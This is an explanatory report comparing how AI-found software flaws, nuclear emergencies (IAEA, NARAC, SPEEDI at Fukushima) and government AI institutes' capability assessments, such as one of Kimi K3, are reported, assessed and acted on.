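*Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in its November 2026 release and more than 5,100 in the year to that point. The number had risen suddenly from an average of about 100 a month a year earlier. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) gives totals of 570 for July, about 620 for August and about 972 for September, and October's total was 1,413. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many flaws.

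A standing team can evidently publish ten times as many fixes as before, but these totals don't show how many reports are still waiting or how long each fix took. The severity ratings are also of little help in predicting which flaws attackers will use. Microsoft rated 63 of November's flaws critical, but the only flaw that month already under attack was in Outlook and had a severity score of 6.5 out of 10.

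Project Glasswing shows the backlog more clearly. Anthropic started it on 7 April 2026, when it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and gave selected organisations access to find flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Within about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, which has its own security staff, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

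Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic and from a dashboard that Openwall (2026) quotes, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

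Between these dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At three patches a day, clearing it would take about four years even if no more reports came in. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because some reports are wrong or duplicate others, and Anthropic can miss fixes that projects make without announcing them.

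Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only the 75 that had been patched, out of 530 Anthropic had reported, so the average time for all of them must be much longer.

Characterizing flaws is a bottleneck even before a report reaches the maintainers. Anthropic hired six security firms as surge capacity to reproduce and rate each possible flaw. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Anthropic had not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws, for lack of capacity.

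VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. KIberblick explains that this figure covers only entries that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed, while the 629 includes every fix Anthropic knows of. VulnCheck's count of duplicates, which is harder to dismiss, rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. This suggests that other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait. Anthropic cites such rediscovery as a reason for its shorter deadlines.

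Companies that scan their own code have fixed flaws faster than open-source projects. Customers of an Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers and a private reporting process. Smaller batches of reports from outsiders can also succeed. Microsoft researchers sent 59 reports to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and 38 led to accepted fixes (Zhang 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*).

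Much of the burden on volunteers is judging the reports they receive. Górny, who packages software for a version of Linux, points out in *The next circle of security hell* (2026) that even after the junk is discarded, somebody must decide how much each remaining flaw matters and whether the proposed fix is sound. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five flaws that an AI report listed as confirmed, and ended up with one security flaw, of low severity. Since 26 October they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so they no longer have a private period to fix those flaws.

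Anthropic began offering projects a faster service, *OSS Scanner*, that month. It sends findings without human review to maintainers who sign up, and they do the checking. Curl's developers rejected 19 of the 34 such reports that the project published, confirmed six as low severity, and had nine still to assess. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with their serious reports.

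## The International Atomic Energy Agency's emergency centre

A country downwind of a damaged reactor depends on the reactor's owner for information, much as customers depend on the maker of faulty software. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs an emergency centre that passes this information between governments. Since 2011 the agency has also been responsible for interpreting it.

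### Two conventions after Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public for nearly three days. Workers at a Swedish power station noticed the fallout first. Five months later the IAEA's members adopted two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 2019) applies when an accident may send radioactive material into another country in amounts that matter for safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply further details, including the likely cause, the expected course of the accident, the amount and composition of the release, the weather and any monitoring results. Together,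 this information would give a receiving country most of a first assessment.

The state's duty is weaker than this list suggests. It must notify "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours, and in practice the state judges whether its accident could matter abroad. It has to supply only the data it has at the time, and it can do so in confidence. The IAEA must pass on the notification at once and give the further details to any member that asks, but the convention does not require it to check any of the information.

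The convention took effect on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption. It has 136 parties, including WHO and the World Meteorological Organization, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

The second treaty, printed in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (2019), lets a country ask other members or the IAEA for help. Those asked must promptly say whether they can help, but they may refuse. The requesting country directs the work on its own territory. Members must also tell the agency in advance, within their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could lend and on what financial terms.

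Much of the treaty covers matters that lawyers would otherwise have to negotiate during the emergency. It exempts visiting experts from arrest and their equipment from customs duties, and makes the host country responsible for most claims over damage the experts cause. But states can opt out of these provisions when they join, so a team may still have to settle its legal position before it travels.

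In the assistance treaty, member countries also ask the agency to provide resources for an initial assessment, but only if the country concerned requests one. The IAEA therefore had some basis for assessing accidents from the start.

### The centre and its contact points

The agency has had some emergency staff since the 1980s. It created the Incident and Emergency Centre in 2005 because the use of nuclear technology was growing and governments feared that someone might use radioactive material maliciously, as the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre* explains. The centre deals with deliberate acts as well as accidents, and this wider remit became important in Ukraine and Iran.

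In early 2024 the centre had 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby, according to the IAEA. It goes into full operation when a report meets set criteria, such as a declared emergency at a nuclear power plant. This is firmer than WHO's rule for its advisers on virus variants, who meet when WHO officials decide to call them.

Each country names a contact point that must be reachable at all hours. Contact points exchange urgent notifications and follow-up reports through the IAEA's secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). A strong earthquake hit western Japan on 1 January 2024, and little more than an hour later the IAEA received a warning through USIE that six nuclear power plants might be affected.

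Earlier arrangements were less reliable. In tests during 2010, the IAEA could not deliver faxes to 23 per cent of the contact points. If each fax failed independently at that rate, the chance of reaching all ten countries in a group of neighbours would be 0.77¹⁰, or about 7 per cent. The agency introduced USIE the following year. Because USIE is a website, it does not depend on working fax machines, but each country still needs someone awake and authorised to act on the message.

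The Response and Assistance Network (RANET) is a register of the experts and equipment that countries offer to lend. Most of its work is on a small scale. In 2012 the IAEA took action in 34 events and offered help in 17 of them, 11 of which began with an earthquake or tsunami. Governments asked for three field missions that year, to estimate people's radiation doses, give medical advice and recover radioactive sources. These missions give the network some practice between large accidents, but recovering a lost source does little to prepare responders for a reactor meltdown.

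### March 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted over the following days. About an hour and a half after the earthquake struck, the agency's seismic specialists alerted the emergency centre, which contacted Japan.

The centre then mostly relayed information. Its head, Buglova, describes roles such as exchanging official information through the contact points, arranging help on request and informing the public in *Response to the Accident at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. The IAEA Director General's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, acknowledges that the agency's role at the time did not include forecasting the course of an accident or assessing its possible consequences. At first, the centre even had difficulty communicating with Japan's contact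 point. Communication improved after Yukiya Amano, then director general, flew to Tokyo a week into the accident and the agency stationed liaison officers there.

Countries rate their own nuclear accidents on an international severity scale that goes up to 7. Japan provisionally rated Fukushima at 4 on 12 March, then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. The IAEA published each rating and attributed it to Japan. By 15 March, while Japan's rating was still 4, the head of France's nuclear safety authority had said publicly that the accident looked like a 6.

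A foreign expert could therefore get closer to the final rating within four days than the official rating did in a week. But a clearer mandate would not have given the IAEA much more information. The tsunami had disabled many of the plant's instruments, so the operator did not know the state of its own reactors. It confirmed only in May that fuel had melted. A wrong guess could also have hurt the IAEA more than a national regulator, because the IAEA relied on Japan's goodwill for its next report.

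The agency's assessments were better supported where it had measurements. Its teams began monitoring radiation around the plant in the second half of March. On 30 March an IAEA official announced that contamination in Iitate, a village about 40 km away and outside the evacuation zone, exceeded one of the agency's criteria for evacuation. The agency advised Japan to assess the situation carefully but had no power to do more. The Japanese government announced on 11 April that it would evacuate the village.

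Governments also gave their citizens in Japan conflicting advice about how far to stay from the plant. According to the 2015 report, they generally explained these differences badly, which caused confusion and concern.

### A mandate to assess and forecast

In September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. Under the plan, the agency's staff were to give governments and the public clear information about the potential consequences of a nuclear emergency, including "analysis of available information and prognosis of possible scenarios". In 2013 the members extended this role from nuclear accidents to all nuclear and radiological emergencies, such as one involving a stolen medical radiation source.

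The current operations manual for this work took effect in February 2020. The IAEA starts with official reports and what it already knows about the plant's design, and asks the country concerned for whatever is missing. For a reactor, the specialists need to know whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether water still covers the fuel and whether the containment is intact. They use this to work out how the accident might develop. They review the assessment with the country, which remains responsible for managing the emergency and protecting its people.

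The agency catches mistakes by consulting the country, whose engineers know the plant best. But a government that would rather say little can also use the consultation to argue about the wording. The Action Plan created no new duty to hand over plant data, so the quality of the agency's forecast still depends on the country's willingness to cooperate.

No reactor has melted down since 2011, so most of the evidence on the new role comes from exercises and wars. The agency runs exercises called ConvEx. The simplest ones test whether contact points answer, while ConvEx-3 is a full simulation held every three to five years.

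Romania hosted the latest ConvEx-3 exercise on 24 and 25 June 2025, which simulated a severe accident at its Cernavodă nuclear power plant. The IAEA (2025) called it the world's largest and most complex international nuclear emergency exercise and expected more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations to take part. The NEA later counted 85 participating national and international organisations over 36 hours. The NEA's task was to collect and report the decisions of governments outside the accident country, which addresses the confusion over conflicting advice in 2011.

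The exercise emphasised assessment and prognosis, among other skills, and the IAEA was to gather participants' feedback for a final report (IAEA, 2025). Attendance figures are a poor measure of its success. Better measures would be how many minutes each notification took, how many contact points missed it and how close the forecasts came to the scripted accident. The exercise also had a cooperative host and a date announced in advance, and a real accident may have neither.

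### Ukraine

Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion. The next day the IAEA reported readings from Ukraine's nuclear regulator of up to 9.46 microsieverts an hour, many times the normal background, and judged them low for that contaminated area. In late April, after the troops had left, IAEA staff measured 6.5 microsieverts an hour at a place where soldiers had dug into the soil. This measurement supported the view that the danger was limited, but it does not verify the earlier readings because it was taken at a different place and on a different date.

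Shelling caused a fire at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Europe's largest, on the night of 3 to 4 March 2022. The agency put its emergency centre into full operation and announced within hours that Ukraine's regulator had reported no change in radiation. The agency had no staff at the plant and could add little information of its own.

This changed on 1 September 2022, when Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, led a team to Zaporizhzhia and left some of its members there. The agency has kept staff at the plant since. When drones struck the site on 7 April 2024, the staff visited the points of impact, including the roof of a reactor building, and the agency published what they saw the same day.

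| Event | First statement on radiation or damage | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Russian seizure of Chernobyl, February 2022 | Next day | Ukrainian readings |
| Shelling at Zaporizhzhia, March 2022 | Within hours | Ukrainian report |
| Drone strikes at Zaporizhzhia, April 2024 | Same day | Inspection by IAEA staff |
| Israeli attack on Natanz, June 2025 | Same day | Iranian report |
| US attack on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, June 2025 | Within hours | Absence of any reported increase |

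The agency has spoken about equally fast with and without staff on site. Their presence has mainly improved the evidence.

The clearest example of a forecast came on 6 June 2023, when the Kakhovka dam broke and the reservoir that supplied Zaporizhzhia's cooling water began to drain. That day the IAEA put the water level at about 16.4 metres, falling by 5 centimetres an hour, and said the pumps would work down to 12.7 metres. At that rate, the water would reach the limit in (16.4 − 12.7) / 0.05 = 74 hours, about three days. The agency added that there was no immediate danger because a separate pond beside the plant held enough water for some months.

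The second half of that forecast proved more accurate than the first. Within two days the plant's managers said that the pumps could probably work at 11 metres or lower. A few days later the agency noticed that two sets of water-level readings differed by about two metres, and asked for access to a nearby power station to find out why. Staff at Zaporizhzhia can notice such discrepancies, but they need permission from the plant's Russian managers to go and check them.

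The occupation also complicates notification. The 1986 convention requires notification from the state whose facility has the accident, or from the state that controls the people who run it. Ukraine owns Zaporizhzhia but Russia controls it, and each has an interest in blaming the other for any damage.

Recent incidents have often involved attacks on people. On 16 July 2026 World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) quoted the agency as condemning the "reported incident", wording that left room for doubt. In late August the agency described three drone incidents over two days, one of which injured two workers near the cooling pond, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi'den Zaporijya Nükleer Santrali'ne İHA saldırısı sonrası itidal çağrısı*. In November Grossi condemned deadly attacks on the plant's employees, according to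 *Гросси решительно осудил атаки на сотрудников ЗАЭС* (2026) from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Radiation monitors don't warn of attacks on staff, although a plant that loses its engineers is more likely to have an accident.

### Iran

Israel attacked Natanz, Iran's main site for enriching uranium, on 13 June 2025. The IAEA confirmed the attack within hours and later that day passed on Iran's report that radiation outside the site had not risen. After American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, the agency announced that no increase in off-site radiation "has been reported". It chose this careful wording because it had no measurements of its own from the sites. Its inspectors were in Iran but could not visit them during the bombing.

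The agency already knew what the buildings contained, because its inspectors had been counting the uranium there for years. Grossi could therefore tell the agency's board on 16 June that there was probably contamination inside Natanz, mainly from material that emits alpha particles and is dangerous if people inhale or swallow it. Satellite images helped the agency judge the damage to the buildings.

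Iran's assurances were harder to check than similar assurances about a reactor would have been. A large release from a reactor sets off monitors in other countries, as Chernobyl's did in Sweden in 1986, so a government cannot hide one for long. Uranium from an enrichment plant mostly settles nearby, and its alpha particles travel only a few centimetres in air. Foreign monitors could rule out a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but they could not show whether the ground around Natanz was contaminated.

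The agency has struggled to regain access to the bombed sites. On 22 June 2026 the US vice president, JD Vance, said that Iran would let inspectors return. The next day Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans for them to visit the damaged facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear sites* (2026). On 24 June Grossi insisted that inspections would happen, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026).

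In late August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The demand may be a pretext, but the lack of agreed rules made it easier to use. Fourteen months after the bombing, the agency was still negotiating for the access it needed to check what Iran had told it within hours of the attack.

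## National nuclear emergency centres

The IAEA has no direct link to the instruments of a damaged reactor and relies on its members for much of the modelling. After the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, it asked Japan's weather agency to forecast where radioactive iodine would drift, according to *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* by ICANPS, the inquiry that Japan's cabinet appointed. A national centre can hold data on its own country's reactors, run such models itself and send people to measure the fallout. The United States and Japan both had these abilities in 2011. An American team flew in and surveyed the area around the plant within six days of the earthquake, but Japan's government ordered the first evacuations without using its own forecasts.

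### The American chain

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and keeps duty officers at its operations centre in Rockville, Maryland. In an accident, the NRC brings in specialists there and at four regional centres to judge the plant's condition and the operator's plans. A data link sends readings from the reactor, and operators must switch it on within an hour of declaring an alert, the second-lowest of four emergency levels. An older NRC plan also requires the agency to be able to assess the consequences outside the plant without relying on the operator's estimate. Every plant must hold an emergency exercise with local services every two years, according to Nuclear News.

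The Energy Department runs the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center (NARAC) at Livermore, California. Sugiyama, Nasstrom and colleagues (2012), in *Atmospheric Dispersion Modeling*, date its creation to the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. NARAC receives weather data from around the world and stores terrain maps. Its software can produce a first forecast of how a release will spread in 5 to 15 minutes, which staff then refine. A presentation by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) shows that, for reactor accidents, NARAC can take the source term (the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material released) from an NRC program called RASCAL. Other countries can request forecasts directly or through the IAEA.

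The department has also measured radiation from aircraft since 1958, according to the Department of Energy's *Aerial Measuring System (AMS)*. In quiet periods, its crews survey nuclear sites and cities to get baseline readings. Mukhopadhyay, Maurer and Wasiolek (2021), in *Aerial Measuring System (AMS)*, describe how the crews respond to a reactor accident. The crews use NARAC's forecast to plan a first flight of about three hours, which finds the width and centre line of the contaminated area. Helicopters then map the area in more detail, and ground teams check the results. An aircraft at 300 metres picks up radiation from a circle about 600 metres across, so the first map is quick but coarse.

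### Estimating a release

The instruments at a damaged plant often cannot show how much radioactive material is escaping, so specialists estimate it from measurements elsewhere. They start with an assumed release, called the source term. They use a weather model to predict the dose rate this release would cause at each place, then adjust the source term so that the predictions match the measurements.

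If the weather and the mix of materials stay the same, doubling the release doubles the dose rate everywhere. The team can therefore run the model for one unit of release and calculate

release = measured dose rate ÷ dose rate predicted for one unit.

Suppose the model predicts that a release of one unit would cause 2 microsieverts an hour in a village. A team measures 100 microsieverts an hour there, after subtracting the natural background. The estimated release is 100 / 2 = 50 units. If the model predicts 0.5 microsieverts an hour per unit in a town further away, the town should receive 50 × 0.5 = 25 microsieverts an hour. Officials can act on that estimate before anyone has taken measurements in the town.

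A second measurement tests the estimate. If the team finds only 5 microsieverts an hour in the town, that reading implies a release of 10 units instead of 50. Changing the assumed size of the release cannot reconcile the two readings, because it would change both predictions in the same proportion. The wind may have turned, or rain may have washed most of the material out of the air near the village. NARAC's staff vary such assumptions until the predicted pattern fits the measurements as well as possible, and then use the average ratio of measured to predicted values to estimate the size of the release.

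Predictions for Fukushima matched the measurements only roughly. Sugiyama and colleagues used 451 hourly readings from 22 monitoring stations. In Fukushima prefecture, 20 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two of the measurements and 71 per cent were within a factor of ten. They estimated that 3.7 quadrillion becquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive material, were released over two days in mid-March (one becquerel is one atomic decay per second). Other groups' published estimates for about the same two days ranged from 2.9 to 17 quadrillion, the highest nearly six times the lowest.

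Another analysis appeared more accurate, but its test was easy. NARAC fitted its model to aerial measurements from 18 March, and 64 per cent of its predictions for 26 March were within a factor of two of the measurements. Little new material had fallen between those dates, so the aircraft were largely measuring the same deposits again.

### Eleven days in March 2011

The Energy Department activated NARAC on 11 March, the day of the earthquake, along with a home team of scientists from five laboratories. The team included experts in monitoring, sampling, weather modelling and dose assessment, according to Livermore's magazine, Science & Technology Review. By late May, 32 of NARAC's staff and other Livermore scientists had spent more than 5,000 hours on the accident and produced over 300 analyses.

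A field team of 33 people left for Japan on 14 March in a military transport plane, with nearly eight tonnes of equipment. The team landed at Yokota Air Base, near Tokyo, at 1.55 a.m. on 16 March and made its first flight, over the base, about six hours later. It began surveys near the plant on 17 March, and the department published the first data on 22 March. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the department's crews had made more than 100 flights and spent 525 hours in the air by 28 May.

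The team brought a detector kit that the department had used for years, made up of a 31-kilogram detector pod, a small recording unit and a laptop. The kit could run on the power supply of almost any aircraft, which was essential because Japan was out of range of the department's own aircraft, according to the NNSA, the part of the department that runs them. *Aerial Measuring System in Japan* (Lyons and Colton, 2012) recounts that the crews fitted the kit to US Air Force aircraft in Japan, whose pilots did not know the survey patterns. A standing network thus supplied the instruments and methods, and the Air Force provided surge capacity in aircraft and pilots.

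The team also brought a way to convert readings taken in the air into dose rates at ground level. Air absorbs some of the radiation, so the correction depends on height. If the reading halved with every 100 metres, for example, the team would multiply a measurement from 300 metres by eight. The team used a correction measured along a test line in the United States and checked it against ground readings in Japan (Moore, 2012, *DOE Role in Fukushima Response*). Moore, who joined the deployment in April, says Japan based its wider evacuation zones that month largely on American measurements.

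American advice was less well founded before these measurements arrived. Throughout the response, NARAC had very little information about conditions inside the reactors and the pools of used fuel, so it modelled hypothetical releases supplied by the NRC. On 16 March the NRC advised Americans within 80 km of the plant to leave, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone. (Moore's timeline has a travel advisory for the same distance on 13 March.) The NRC's chairman told Congress on the 16th that he believed, wrongly, that one of the pools had lost its water. The advice was defensible as a precaution, because releases were continuing and could have become much worse. But the surveys later showed that the heaviest contamination lay in a band to the north-west, a pattern that a circular zone could not match.

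Japan also tried to measure radiation from the air, with less success. On 12 March a military helicopter flew to a sports park in northern Japan to collect monitoring staff, waited about ten minutes and left. The staff arrived within an hour and a half. ICANPS found that the ministries had not properly agreed on a meeting time, and the crew's radio could not reach headquarters. An explosion at the plant on 14 March prevented further military flights, and Japan made its first aerial measurements on 25 March, eight days after the Americans.

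Even the American maps did not reach everyone who needed them. Japan's foreign ministry forwarded them to the nuclear regulator on 18 and 20 March, but ICANPS could not establish whether the regulator's team for residents' safety ever saw them. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, had been responsible for evaluating radiation measurements since 16 March. It did not receive the maps until the science ministry asked the foreign ministry on 21 March to send them.

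### The French centre

France used to divide this work between a regulator, ASN, and a technical institute, IRSN, whose crisis centre near Paris received plant data and ran the models. IRSN's specialists assessed the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world: the metal around the fuel, the cooling circuit and the containment building. They then forecast which might fail. On 1 January 2025 the two merged into a single authority, ASNR.

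IRSN had shown in 2017 that a centre can estimate a release without knowing where it happened. Monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that autumn, but no country reported an accident. IRSN modelled releases from many places and compared the results with the measurements. On 9 November, about five weeks after the first detections, it announced that the material had most probably come from between the Volga and the Urals, and estimated the release at 100 to 300 trillion becquerels. Russia's state nuclear company denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were harmless, so nobody had to make an urgent decision based on the estimate.

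Critics of the merger, including many IRSN staff, feared that experts would lose their independence from the officials who use their advice. But in an emergency, a single authority has one fewer handover between the people who do the calculations and the people who advise the government. Japan had serious trouble with such handovers in 2011.

### How SPEEDI lost its plant data

Japan's counterpart to NARAC was SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information. The science ministry was in charge of it, and the nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission and Fukushima prefecture all had terminals. Japan rehearsed nuclear emergencies every year, and SPEEDI was part of the plan. The system was meant to receive data from the damaged plant, combine them with weather and terrain data, and forecast doses around the plant.

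The plant data never arrived after the earthquake because a relay device was in a building without an emergency generator and its backup battery was not connected. When TEPCO, the plant's operator, installed the device in November 2010, the cable to the battery was too short, and nobody had fixed this before the earthquake. ICANPS doubts that a longer cable would have made much difference, because the battery might have lasted only about two hours and the government's own data line also failed within two hours of the earthquake.

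SPEEDI could still forecast where a release would go. From 4 p.m. on 11 March, its operators ran it every hour, assuming a release of one unit, and sent the maps to the agencies. The table compares these forecasts, as ICANPS describes them, with the government's orders for the area around the plant.

| Order | Forecast direction of a release |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 9.23 p.m.: evacuate within 3 km | Out to sea until 5 a.m. |
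| 12 March, 5.44 a.m.: evacuate within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, then south, west and north |
| 12 March, 6.25 p.m.: evacuate within 20 km | North at first, then mostly out to sea until morning |
| 15 March, 11 a.m.: stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | South-west, then west to north-west until 2 a.m. |

The forecasts would probably have changed little about the first evacuation, because the wind was blowing out to sea, but they could have improved the timing of the next two. The most important case was 15 March, when the dose rate at the plant's gate reached 11,930 microsieverts an hour in the morning, a clear sign of a large release. Many people left the area despite the order to stay indoors, and those who set out from Minamisoma and Namie after about 3 p.m. probably travelled in the same direction as the radioactive material. ICANPS's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* suggests that they could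 have reduced their exposure by staying indoors until about 7 the next morning, when, according to SPEEDI's forecast, the wind would carry the material out to sea.

These forecasts were fairly accurate. In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Chino compared them with readings that Fukushima prefecture published in 2012. The predicted direction was usually right, with a lag of up to about three hours, but the forecasts were poor when the air was nearly still. After workers heard an explosion at about 6 a.m. on 15 March, the regulator requested a special forecast and had it by 6.51. It correctly predicted that the north-west would be contaminated that evening. Chino works for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor developed SPEEDI, but the comparison uses public measurements that others can check.

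The government used SPEEDI forecasts to decide where to send monitoring teams, but not to advise residents which way to go. The local emergency headquarters received a forecast at 2.32 a.m. on 15 March, and the science ministry says SPEEDI helped it get a team quickly to the contaminated area in the north-west. That evening the ministry's monitoring car measured 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie.

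### Rival explanations

ICANPS blames officials' mistaken belief that SPEEDI was useless for evacuations without plant data. They believed this because a forecast for one unit of release doesn't give an actual dose. An official guideline described how to use the system when the source term was unknown, but the agencies had never agreed whether it applied to evacuation. The local emergency centre failed, and the agencies had no plan for who would then run SPEEDI and publish its results.

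The confusion continued on 16 March, when the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, gave the Nuclear Safety Commission the job of evaluating radiation measurements. Nobody at the meeting mentioned SPEEDI. The science ministry decided that the instruction covered SPEEDI and sent the system's two operators to the commission. The commission thought it had only gained permission to run its own calculations.

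The commission then worked backwards from measurements to the release, much as NARAC did. On 23 March it published an estimate that small children beyond the evacuation zone might have received high thyroid doses. The calculation assumed that they had stayed outdoors all day, so the government measured children's thyroids before deciding whether to widen the zone. None of the readings exceeded the screening level. The agencies released the rest of SPEEDI's results only between late April and 3 May, after Edano overruled a plan to withhold some of them to avoid confusing the public.

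Parliament set up its own inquiry, NAIIC, which describes itself as the first independent commission of its kind in Japan's constitutional history (NAIIC, 2012). According to Chino's summary, NAIIC reached a different conclusion, that SPEEDI's forecasts were of limited use for evacuation decisions and Japan should strengthen its radiation monitoring instead. A forecast for one unit of release shows where material would go if it escaped at a given hour, but not when the reactor will release it. The timing matters because an evacuation takes hours, and on 12 March the predicted direction changed from the sea to the north-west in an afternoon.

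In a July 2012 report, the science ministry tried to justify keeping the forecasts from the public, according to The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012). The newspaper pointed out that some people had fled to places with higher radiation. In its 2011 report to the IAEA, the Japanese government had emphasised that SPEEDI could not perform its main function, forecasting actual doses, without plant data.

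The failed data link explains why SPEEDI could not forecast doses, but not why officials ignored the directions on the maps they had every hour. ICANPS's explanation accounts for that better, and it is most convincing for 15 March, when officials had both a high reading at the gate and a forecast pointing inland. NAIIC's doubts are stronger for the first orders, when nobody knew whether or when a large release would come. American practice is also to base early evacuation decisions mainly on the plant's condition and outlook, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

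Japan's new nuclear regulator sided with NAIIC in 2014 and decided not to use SPEEDI for evacuation decisions. It bases the first evacuation orders on the plant's condition and relies on radiation measurements after a release. In 2011, systematic monitoring around Fukushima did not begin until 15 March, the day residents most needed the results.

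## Government AI institutes and the seven-day assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download the parameters by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of how well the model could attack computers. They used tests they had already run on other models, so they did not have to design any that week.

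### The institutes before July 2026

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then used capture-the-flag problems, in which a model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Later it built simulated company networks. It needed harder tests because the models kept getting too good for the old ones. No model could solve its expert-level problems before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

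The American counterpart, part of the standards agency NIST, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI during the events of spring and summer 2026. It is now called CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", in line with the Trump administration's campaign to rename AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).

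The British institute, UK AISI, is much larger than CAISI. It has £360 million in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, part of it a loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. UK AISI is also better connected. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. CAISI has highly regarded technical staff but less political protection. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.

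The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share research and access, and exchange staff. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, they jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release, publishing the first results that November and the second in December. They had therefore completed at least two joint assessments before Kimi K3.

CAISI also chairs a taskforce of American agencies called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members in November 2024, including the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce covers nuclear,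 chemical and biological dangers as well as cyberattacks, and its members were to contribute specialists and equipment for joint tests. A centre with $15 million could not hire those specialists itself. But the announcement doesn't specify any event that would require the members to meet, so outsiders can't easily tell whether TRAINS would assemble quickly for a new model.

### A network for measurement

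The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

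The new name reflects the network's narrower purpose of agreeing on how to measure AI models. The American centre also wants the network to promote innovation and "reflect American values", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, improving elicitation and logging what a model does. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as advice for outside testers.

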